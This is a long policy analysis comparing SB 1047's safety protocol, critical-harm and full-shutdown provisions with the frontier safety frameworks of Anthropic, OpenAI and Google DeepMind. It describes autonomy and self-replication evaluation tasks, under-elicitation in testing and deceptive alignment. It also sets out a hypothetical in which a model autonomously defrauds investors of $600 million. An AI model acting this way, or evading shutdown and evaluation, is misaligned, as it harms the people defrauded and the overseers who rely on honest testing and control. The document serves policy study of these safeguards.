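The bill required developers to review the protocol every year, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised only periodic updates or reviews. Anthropic published its first full revision nearly thirteen months after the original, so a yearly deadline would not have changed its pace much. OpenAI's monthly reports could include proposals to change its framework, which gave it more chances to revise than the bill's yearly review, but OpenAI had no duty to review the whole document by a fixed date.

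All three companies published their frameworks in full, but the frameworks differed from SB 1047's protocol in what they left out altogether. Anthropic, for instance, was working out with biosecurity experts which abilities would make a model dangerous, and it did not publish the results. It said it would share as much as was useful and safe with relevant parties. SB 1047 would have required the protocol to include the testing procedure. The developer could have redacted the published copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law made confidential, and the Attorney General could have asked to read the redacted parts. California's public-records law would not have applied to the Attorney General's copies.

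The bill also required developers to keep the unredacted protocol, with dated records of every revision, for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. After an accident, investigators could have established which version was in force when the developer made a particular decision. Anthropic kept a public version history in the RSP, but it did not cover anything the company left unpublished.

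### Could an outsider check?

Item (B) required the protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. This was hard in practice, as one commitment from Anthropic and one from OpenAI show.

Anthropic committed itself to having its level 3 security measures in place before it trained a model any further than the level 3 threshold. One way to reach the threshold was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined this as a 50% success rate on the tasks in an appendix. To find out whether a model had crossed the line, an outsider with full access to it would have to do the following:

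1. Take the five tasks in the appendix. Besides the birthday test, they include setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that collects customers' access keys, and writing a program that spreads a language-model agent across badly protected computers in a test network.
2. Give the model ten attempts at each task and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic budgeted about $1,000 for each attempt, so the whole exercise would cost up to $50,000.
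3. Count the passes. Half of five is 2.5, so three passes reach the threshold.

This is unusually concrete, but repeating the test might give a different result. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of passing a given task in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five tasks is about 77%. If Anthropic and an outside tester each ran the test once on that model, they would reach different conclusions more than a third of the time. Anthropic could answer that it set the threshold low for this reason, to give a warning well before the danger.

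It is harder to tell which tasks count. The body of the policy refers to the tasks "listed" in the appendix, but the appendix calls them examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change. Readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued over this in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. They disagreed about Anthropic's report on its 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, because the report treated 50% on five tasks as a "yellow line". An Anthropic employee explained that a yellow line is the score at which the company can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, somewhat below the point where the ability is definitely present. A critic replied that the original policy made 50% the threshold itself and left Anthropic no room for judgement.

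Another participant reread the text and concluded that the threshold referred to a general class of tasks, each taking an expert two to eight hours, rather than to the five examples. On that reading, Anthropic had neither broken nor clearly changed its policy, though it had either chosen or explained its yellow line badly. The critic accepted this and corrected the claim. Several well-informed people needed a long exchange to settle what the commitment meant, so the commitment failed the test of item (B), whether or not Anthropic had kept it.

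The commitment has another weakness. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, objected that the 50% boundary was hard to relate to any amount of risk to society. A tester could find that a model had passed three of five tasks without learning how much more likely a disaster had become. Item (B) would not have helped, because it concerned only whether the developer had followed its own rules.

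OpenAI's main commitment is to release only models that score "medium" or below with safeguards. The rule is clear, but the scoring is difficult. For biological and similar weapons, a medium model meaningfully helps experts, while a high one meaningfully helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology. OpenAI's example test compares students using a search engine with students who also have the model, but gives only the placeholder result "X% vs X%". If the students with the model did ten percentage points better, an outsider could not tell from the framework whether the model should still count as medium.

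*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the beta "clearly underspecified" for this reason. Every test was only an illustration, and OpenAI had not yet launched its scorecard, the running record of ratings in each category. OpenAI later narrowed the gap. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it has published its findings with each major release, starting with GPT-4o in May 2024. Readers could now see OpenAI's rating of a model and check it against the rule on release, but they would still need the test data and access to the model without its safeguards to check whether the rating was correct.

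OpenAI could have satisfied item (B) without supplying those numbers by replacing the scores with procedural rules, such as requiring the Safety Advisory Group to review every report before release. An auditor could easily confirm compliance from meeting minutes, but such a protocol would prove little about the model, which is why the bill also needed item (A).

### Anthropic's review of its first year

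Anthropic did check its own compliance. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 15 October, reported that the company's first review had found a small number of cases in which it fell short of the full letter of the policy:

- Staff finished one set of tests three days late.
- The policy did not make clear how and where the company should record changes to its placeholder tests.
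- In some tests, staff might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques. One is to have the model reason step by step, and another is to let it try several times and keep the best answer.

Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. Its reasons were that it had used the extra three days to improve the tests, that the tests it substituted for the placeholders were more accurate, and that the results still left its models well short of the thresholds. These explanations are plausible, but they are the company's assessment of itself, and outsiders had no data to confirm them.

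The third finding is the most important, because a test that fails to bring out a model's abilities can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's accounts also differ on this finding. The announcement refers to "slightly better" performance. In the LessWrong discussion, the Anthropic employee, who had worked on the new policy, wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, meaning that the tests drew out noticeably less than the model could do. The employee added that the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the result. Both accounts lead to the same conclusion about safety, but someone who read only the announcement would have thought the tests fell short by less.

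An outsider in the same discussion pointed to a lapse that is not among the examples in Anthropic's announcement. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of its security measures once RAND, an American research institute, finished a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, and by October the list had not appeared. The omission probably did little harm, because no Anthropic model yet needed level 3 security. Still, outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept this promise without any access to the company.

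Anthropic concluded from its review that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. The new version raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. Readers quickly disagreed over whether the company had to start or finish the tests within that time.

Under SB 1047, a three-day delay would have breached the duty to follow the protocol as written, though it would have been too harmless to bring a financial penalty. But a company that expects to answer for every missed deadline has an incentive to promise less, and Anthropic had loosened its schedule even with no law in force. Anthropic had already told the legislature in its July letter that applying the RSP to one product launch "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic took these ambiguities as a reason to leave the contents of protocols to the companies, but they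 could equally be a reason for the bill's annual review, which would have required developers to look for them.

### How specific the frameworks are now

Anthropic's 2024 revision started a continuing argument about specificity. A representative of SaferAI, a French non-profit, complained that Anthropic had replaced measurable definitions with descriptions. One new threshold, for example, replaced the 50% mark with the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Others replied that the old threshold was less precise than it looked because it relied on placeholder tasks. They also thought the new security standard was clearer in one way, because it specified which attackers Anthropic had to keep out and which were out of scope.

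One critic first called the new security standard too vague, but later decided that a company should commit to a result, provided that outside auditors checked whether it had achieved it. Nobody yet knew which safeguards would work best, so a promise to install particular ones might waste money. SB 1047 had a roughly similar structure, in which item (A) set the result, item (B) made it possible to check, and outside firms would carry out yearly audits.

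Without an outside check, a company can also change whether it meets its standard by changing the standard. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow its level 3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic announced and logged the change, as the bill would have required. Under the bill, a court could also have asked whether the weaker standard still amounted to reasonable care.

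OpenAI made a similar trade in 2025. The beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* had a definite rule that a model must score medium or below to be deployed, but the score was vague. Under the second version, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which moves the judgement from the rating to the safeguards. OpenAI now also writes a Safeguards Report explaining how it designed the protections and tested whether they work. This gives a reviewer more evidence than the beta did, but no fixed standard to measure it against.

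METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes matching passages from the companies' policies side by side. An edition that includes Anthropic's October 2024 text and OpenAI's beta framework shows that the companies had settled on the same parts: dangerous abilities to watch for, tests, and safeguards that grow with the risk. But having these parts does not make a policy precise, and the paper's first version includes passages from Google DeepMind even though the company had not yet written its tests.

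Anthropic rewrote its policy again in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the main addition as a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security. Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals when its models reach the threshold for automating AI research. The person who led the rewrite explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

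The later text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It has separate sections on the contents and timing of regular risk reports, on redactions and on external review. An outsider can check these parts most readily, by seeing whether a report has appeared and how much of it the company has redacted. The goals are harder to judge. GovAI notes that Anthropic calls them "ambitious but achievable" and has said it will report on whether it meets them. Anthropic accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly", but a third party applying item (B) would have to decide what counts as pursuing a goal seriously enough.

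## Critical harm compared with capability thresholds

Almost every duty in the protocol depended on the term "critical harm". A developer had to test whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, safeguard against it, and withhold the model if too much risk remained. The companies' frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which a model can cross without harming anyone.

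### The definition in section 22602(g)

In the enrolled bill, the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical harm. In each case a covered model, or a derivative of one, must have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them.
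- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Its conduct must lead to death, great bodily injury, or the damage or loss of property. It must also be conduct that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a person did it, and only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence count, along with soliciting or aiding them.
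- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of a severity comparable to the harms above.

The $500 million figure would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether it meant dozens of people or thousands, and whether the injured counted.

Under one of the bill's three exclusions, harm did not count as critical harm if someone caused it using information that the model had merely repeated and that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources. Covered models and their derivatives did not count as public sources, so a developer could not excuse its model because a rival's covered model gave the same answer. Smaller models did count. If a free model that cost $60 million to train already gave out the information, the developer of a covered model could have relied on that. Anthropic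 had taken a stricter approach in a footnote to its 2023 RSP. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it measured risk against a baseline that left out other companies' language models of any size.

A second exclusion applied to harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the harm. For example, a developer would not have been responsible if a criminal had used its model only to translate the menus of a hacking tool that already worked.

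The remaining exclusion covered harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Read literally, this excluded very little, because no model can do harm unless somebody has created it. But the word "storing" clearly meant that if thieves stole a model because the developer had stored it carelessly, the developer could not use this exclusion to put all the blame on them.

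### Outcomes and abilities

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which helps explain how the bill differs from the frameworks. A capability threshold identifies an ability that may pose an unacceptable risk to society without effective precautions. A risk threshold puts numbers on the unacceptable risk itself, such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome. Critical harm is roughly half of a risk threshold, because the drafters put a number on severity, at least for property damage, but used only the word "unreasonable" for likelihood. How a court would have interpreted that word depends on the standard of reasonable care.

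The bill was still preventive, because its duties applied before any harm had happened. But under the enrolled bill, a developer had to estimate the risk in the setting it was planning, whereas under a framework it judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and then looks for safeguards that suit the setting. For example, a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen poses a small risk while five vetted researchers use it on a secure network, and a much larger one once anyone can download it. Under a framework, the model has crossed the threshold in both settings.

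Capability thresholds are easier to test than critical harm. A company can, for example, give the model a set of laboratory problems and count the correct answers. No test measures the chance that somebody will use the model to kill a large number of people, because that also depends on who the attackers are, what else they can obtain and how good the defences are. But a list of capabilities covers only the dangers that its writers thought of. The bill's category of "other grave harms" would have covered an unforeseen disaster, although a developer could hardly have written a test for it in advance.

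Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The tests in the companies' frameworks could have covered much of that assessment, but the developer would also have had to decide how likely the harm was, which the frameworks did not require.

### Hazardous capability in the April text

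The bill was originally closer to the frameworks. The text of 16 April defined a hazardous capability as a model's ability to be used to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to ...". The companies' definitions contain the same comparison. Anthropic compared a model with search engines and textbooks, Google DeepMind with "other means", and OpenAI with "existing resources".

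The April text also separated a model's hazardous capabilities from its safeguards, as company safety frameworks do. A developer that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption needed safeguards good enough to stop anyone from using a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm. The enrolled text merged the two steps into one test of whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

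The change removed three things from the bill: the explicit comparison with a world without the model, the required margin for safety, and a clause that barred a developer from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Only the exclusion for public information and the word "materially" still partly served the purpose of the comparison. The enrolled text barred release and most uses inside the company, but allowed training and reasonable evaluation to continue.

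The new wording also had advantages. The April definition concerned an ability "to be used to enable" harm, which fits deliberate misuse better than damage a model does by accident. The enrolled text covered harm that a model "caused" as well as harm it enabled. It also ruled out an argument about autonomous crime that was possible under the April definition. Because people already commit very large frauds without AI, a developer might have argued that a $500 million theft was not significantly harder without its model, and that an ability to commit one was therefore not hazardous.

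### How large a harm

OpenAI and Anthropic described far worse outcomes than the bill's threshold for critical harm. OpenAI's beta framework defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. Anthropic referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gave no figure in 2024 and wrote only of "severe" harm.

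If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the companies' figure is at least 400 times the bill's $500 million. Anthropic's definition was also narrower because it counted only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. The bill required only that a model materially help cause the harm.

The ratio overstates the difference in practice. The companies used these figures to describe the kind of danger their documents addressed, and none had to show that a model could do $200 billion of damage before applying stronger safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was the ability to automate attacks on poorly defended organisations, which people with limited expertise can already carry out by hand. A model could cross that threshold while being capable of far less than $500 million of damage. So the bill could have applied to some harms that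 were too small for the frameworks, and the frameworks could require safeguards for some abilities that posed little risk of a critical harm.

### The thresholds, domain by domain

The table compares the bill's critical harms with the thresholds in developers' 2023 and 2024 frameworks. For OpenAI, it lists the "high" level, the lowest at which the framework barred release.

| Danger | SB 1047, enrolled bill | Anthropic, AI Safety Level 3 | OpenAI, "high" | Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels |
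|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mass casualties from a weapon, including a radiological or nuclear one | Access would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | "Enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or helps anyone with basic training to create a threat | "Significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", or an expert to develop novel ones |
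| Cyberattack | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure | The same general definition, with no separate cyber threshold | Develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention", or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | "Fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on poorly defended organisations, or enabling an amateur to carry out "sophisticated and severe attacks" |
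| Autonomous action | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from conduct that would be a crime | A 50% success rate on tasks that show early signs of self-replication | Completes "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" | "Autonomously acquiring resources" to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Persuasion | Not listed | Not tracked | As persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | Not tracked |

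The companies used their thresholds differently. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a 2024 commentary, pointed out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI rated individual capabilities, while Anthropic's safety levels applied to the model as a whole. At Anthropic, one dangerous capability was enough to move a model to level 3, with all of that level's security and release measures. Google DeepMind intended to choose measures for each capability separately.

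**Biological and chemical weapons.** The three companies' frameworks and the bill agreed most closely here. All addressed models that would let more people make weapons, and OpenAI's framework went into the most detail. Its "critical" rating was for a model that could let an expert create something comparable to the most dangerous class of pathogens, let anyone create a known threat, or run the whole process of making one through connected equipment. Google DeepMind's 2024 thresholds covered only biology. The company said its existing tests already dealt with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and that it might add them to the framework later. The commentary called these priorities sensible, because a biological attack can spread and AI could probably help with one more easily.

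**Cyberattack.** The bill's cyberattack definition covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously weaken security, the economy or public health and safety in California. The frameworks had no such limit. They graded models by how difficult an attack was and how much of it the model could do alone. If a gang had used instructions from a model to extort $2 billion from clothing retailers, the crime would not have met the bill's cyberattack definition. It would have met the definition of autonomous crime only if the model had done the work with little supervision. The closest match to the bill was Google DeepMind's threshold for helping amateurs, which gave the disruption of critical national infrastructure as an example.

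**Autonomous action.** The companies worried about losing control of a model, so they wanted to know whether it could copy itself, support itself or speed up AI research. OpenAI's "critical" level, for example, included a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. The bill's drafters were concerned with what a model did to other people. A model that rented servers and ran ten copies of itself would have crossed Google DeepMind's threshold without causing a critical harm. A single enormous theft would have been a critical harm even if the model that committed it had shown no ability to replicate.

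Google DeepMind's first framework also treated autonomy as a problem of misuse by people with bad intentions. It left models that act against their developers' wishes for a later version. The bill did not distinguish between harm caused by a criminal using a model and harm caused by a model that had gone wrong on its own.

OpenAI was the only one of the three developers to track persuasion. Its scale ran from a model as persuasive as a poor-quality article to one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI expected that a model at the "high" level could dramatically affect elections. The harm from a swayed election is hard to express in casualties or dollars, and a court would probably not have counted it among "other grave harms to public safety and security". Anthropic said that it dealt with misinformation in work outside the RSP.

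### A novice and a known pathogen

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model, without safeguards, gives a student who has taken one undergraduate biology course substantial help in making a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people. No attack has occurred.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the model would be at level 3 if its help went well beyond what the student could get from a search engine or a textbook, and if it gave that help reliably. Reliability matters because level 2 included models whose weapons information was too unreliable to use. At level 3, Anthropic would have to pause training until its security could probably keep out non-state attackers such as terrorist groups. Before release, outside experts would have to spend many hours trying to get dangerous help from the safeguarded model and fail. Anthropic would also need automated systems to detect misuse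 and would have to make sure prompts and answers were kept for at least 30 days. It warned that these tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a model with public weights.

OpenAI would rate the model "high" before safeguards. It would have to tighten security and could not release the model until safeguards had lowered the rating to "medium", though it accepted that restricting access to trusted users might be enough. If the model could give the same help to someone with no training, OpenAI would rate it "critical" and would also have to stop developing it until safeguards had lowered the rating to "high".

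Google DeepMind would find that the model had reached the threshold for helping amateurs. It would draw up a response plan and might pause release or further development. But the company had not yet matched its thresholds with particular protections, so the model's protections could have been strong or fairly light.

Under the enrolled bill, the developer would have to record that the model was reasonably capable of enabling a critical harm. It could finish training and continue evaluating the model, but could not release the model or put it to ordinary use inside the company unless safeguards reduced the risk of a mass-casualty attack to a reasonable level. If the developer released the model, it would have to describe the danger in its first statement of compliance, due to the Attorney General within 30 days of release.

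The bill's weak point in this example was its exclusion for public information. A textbook might contain every fact the model gave the student, but the model helped mainly by choosing the relevant facts, putting them in order and explaining why an experiment had failed. A developer could argue that all the information was publicly accessible. The Attorney General could reply that no textbook contained advice about that particular failed experiment. I find the Attorney General's argument stronger, but the bill's text does not settle the question.

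### A $600 million fraud

Suppose a company gives a model a goal and leaves it to work alone, and the model deceives investors into sending it $600 million.

Under the enrolled bill this would be a critical harm. The loss is above $500 million, the model acted with limited oversight, and fraud is a crime of intent. The example is close enough to the line for small changes to matter:

- If a person had supervised the model throughout and used it to write the letters, the autonomous-crime category would not apply, and it is hard to see which other category would.
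- If the model had taken $1 million from each of 600 victims in separate schemes, a court would have to decide whether to add the losses together. The cyberattack category expressly covered a "series" of attacks, but the autonomous-crime category had no such wording.
- If inflation ran at 3% a year, the threshold would pass $600 million at the seventh annual adjustment, in 2032, and the same fraud would no longer count.

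The developer would not automatically be liable, since the bill punished violations of the duties it imposed and not the harm itself. But the developer would probably have to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model doing something autonomously that no user had requested.

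None of the companies had a threshold for fraud, and $600 million is a small fraction of the damage that Anthropic and OpenAI considered catastrophic. Anthropic did mention fraud as one way a model might gather resources to survive without human help. If the model could also pass three of the five autonomy tasks, it would be at level 3. If Anthropic had already released the model and the fraud showed that earlier tests had underestimated it, the company had promised to stop offering it to new customers and to check existing uses for serious risks.

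OpenAI's beta framework rated a model "medium" for persuasion if it would significantly aid "typical scams", and "medium" for autonomy if it could carry out chains of actions and acquire resources. Together these ratings come close to describing the fraudulent model, and OpenAI could release a model rated medium in every category. Google DeepMind's thresholds would apply only if the model used the money to run more copies of itself or had stolen the money through automated hacking.

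The bill therefore reached further than the frameworks in this example, while in the pathogen example the frameworks called for action earlier, during training.

### How the companies redrew their thresholds

Anthropic changed its thresholds first, in October 2024. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the new version as requiring level 3 safeguards for models that could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do AI research and development autonomously. Self-replication, the subject of the 2023 tasks, no longer had its own level 3 threshold. In version 2.2, effective May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is close to the enrolled bill's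 idea of unreasonable risk.

OpenAI made larger changes in April 2025. Its new framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI replaced its four ratings with two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which cover risks it does not yet understand well enough to test. It also defined "severe harm" with a number for human casualties. The term now means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

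OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that society as a whole has to respond to many of the problems of persuasion but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. He pointed out that OpenAI had earlier described the critical level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their interests. His objection is fair, since a model with that ability could presumably do damage on almost any scale.

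The new cybersecurity levels also drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum mirror, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". The author worried that OpenAI had tied High to automation, because a model might greatly help human hackers before it could automate their work.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added to its list. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that the February 2025 version addressed deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might pursue its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It also covers "harmful manipulation", a danger similar to the one that OpenAI dropped. A lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, is for significant risks that appear before a model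 reaches a critical level.

Version 3.1 also brought Google DeepMind closer to the enrolled bill, because a model that reaches a threshold may go ahead if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement depends partly on what other publicly available models can do. Google DeepMind reasons that if they are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this argument, and the bill would have ruled out a version of it, since a developer could not treat a rival's covered model as a public source of information. The argument makes sense for one company considering one release, but if every company uses it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

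### Models that have reached a threshold

When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models", in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. In May 2025, however, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies described the step as a precaution, since they had not shown that the models were dangerous but could no longer confidently rule it out.

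In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that after testing a coming model, Astra, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

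The phrase "cannot rule out" resembles the wording of the April version of SB 1047, which required a developer that could not reasonably exclude a hazardous capability to treat the model as though it might have one. The enrolled bill had no such default. To release Astra under the enrolled bill, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the safeguards still left an unreasonable risk of an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

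## Full shutdown compared with promises to pause

A developer that finds its model too dangerous needs a rule about when to stop and a practical means of stopping. SB 1047 had separate provisions for each. Section 22603(c) banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the "full shutdown" provisions covered the means of stopping. The companies' frameworks consisted mostly of rules. In them, the companies promised to pause training or hold back a release if safeguards fell behind the model's abilities, but they wrote little about how they would switch off a model already in use.

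### The ability to stop

In the enrolled text, the California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to do this "promptly" before training began. The bill did not specify when the developer had to use this capability. The developer chose the conditions for a shutdown and had to describe them in its protocol.

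*SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, notes that the bill did not prescribe a shutdown method either. For a company that ran its model only on its own servers, the work would have been largely organisational. The company would have needed a list of every running copy, including those its staff used, and somebody with the authority to stop them all. The requirement is harder to apply to a model that a cloud company runs for its own customers under contract. The bill did not define "controlled", so a court might have had to read the contract to decide whether the developer needed to be able to stop those copies.

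When shutting down a model, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If an electricity company used the model to balance its grid, for example, a sudden shutdown might black out a city. The developer could still have shut the model down, since it only had to weigh the risk.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, mainly cloud companies, to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran its models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This duty applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would pass the bill's 10^26-operation threshold in under twelve days. If a developer could not or would not stop a model on rented machines, the state could have turned to the operator. The April text had mentioned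 shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The enrolled text dropped those words and did not specify when operators should use the capability.

Anthropic asked the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee to delete the whole section on clusters, arguing that its rules on identifying customers duplicated federal ones and had nothing to do with developer safety, but the section stayed in. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill did not object to the shutdown duty. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener took this to mean that OpenAI accepted the ability to shut down a model "in your possession" as reasonable. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of that, but the provision's best-known critics were worried about copies held by other people.

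### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run, and they cannot switch off the copies afterward. The bill's early wording seemed to require them to be able to, and the drafters rewrote the definition of full shutdown several times.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies that strangers had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Amended, 16 April | The model and all its copies and derivatives, on all machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Included, if "a person" meant anyone |
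| Amended, 5 June | The same, but only on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Excluded if the copy came with a standard licence that anyone could accept |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Training, the covered model, and derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded, because the bill now classed an unmodified copy as a derivative |
| Enrolled, 3 September | Training, and covered models and derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded |

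The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, objected to the early wording of the shutdown requirement in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It argued that developers lose control of a model "by design" once a third party downloads it, and it wanted the legislature to figure out how a shutdown could work for open models before requiring one.

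Wiener replied that he had never meant the shutdown requirement to cover released copies. In his May open letter on SafeSecureAI (2024), the campaign's website, he wrote that the requirement stopped applying once a developer open-sourced its model. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report, says he also promised an amendment to make this clear. The April wording was at best ambiguous, so the critics had a fair point about the text even if they misjudged his intention.

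The June fix was clumsy because the definition still included copies on cluster operators' machines, and so needed an exception for models that people had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This describes an open-source licence without using the term. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient.

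Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed the simpler test of control. Its staff explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model instead of the model itself. Downloaded models would therefore not contain "an immutable kill switch".

### What was left of the objection

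The control test answered the complaint that the bill demanded the impossible, but it also left a gap in the bill's protection. Mowshowitz had already pointed out the same gap in the June exception in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He believed the bill had never been meant to make developers shut down other people's copies, but he argued that open models "cannot comply with the actual safety need" behind the provision and had simply been exempted from it. If a model with public weights turned out to help people make a pathogen, no one could withdraw it.

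Supporters of open models still had another worry, which the definition of shutdown could not settle. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the bill as passed, concluded that the bill did not target open models but could significantly affect the publication of weights. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), from the maker of Firefox, still warned of "serious harm" to the open-source ecosystem while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

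The bill's pre-release duties covered derivatives as well as the original model. A company that keeps its weights private can release a model cautiously, watch for misuse, and then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and other people can remove its safeguards. The bill might therefore have allowed a company to offer a model as an online service but not to publish its weights.

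The campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that a developer would not have "materially enabled" a harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This would have helped developers whose models were well behind the best, but it would have given little reassurance to those at the frontier, since few criminals can spend $100 million on training.

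In the 2024 essay *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the research laboratory Answer.AI urged legislators to regulate the deployment of a model in a product or service, but not the release of its weights. It saw no safety reason to treat deployment inside a company differently from deployment to the public. This approach would have removed the burden on open developers completely, and it would work well against careless businesses. It would do much less against someone who downloads a model to commit a crime and would ignore deployment rules. Whether the bill's treatment of open models was fair depends largely on how many such people there are and how much a model would help them, and in 2024 nobody had good evidence on either.

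### The ban on use and release

Section 22603(c) was the bill's nearest equivalent to a company's promise to hold back a dangerous model. The April text told developers to "refrain from" commercial, public or widespread use of a covered model if an unreasonable risk remained. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that Merriam-Webster defined "refrain" in terms of not giving in to passing impulses, and worried that a developer would only have to try its best. They replaced the phrase with a flat prohibition.

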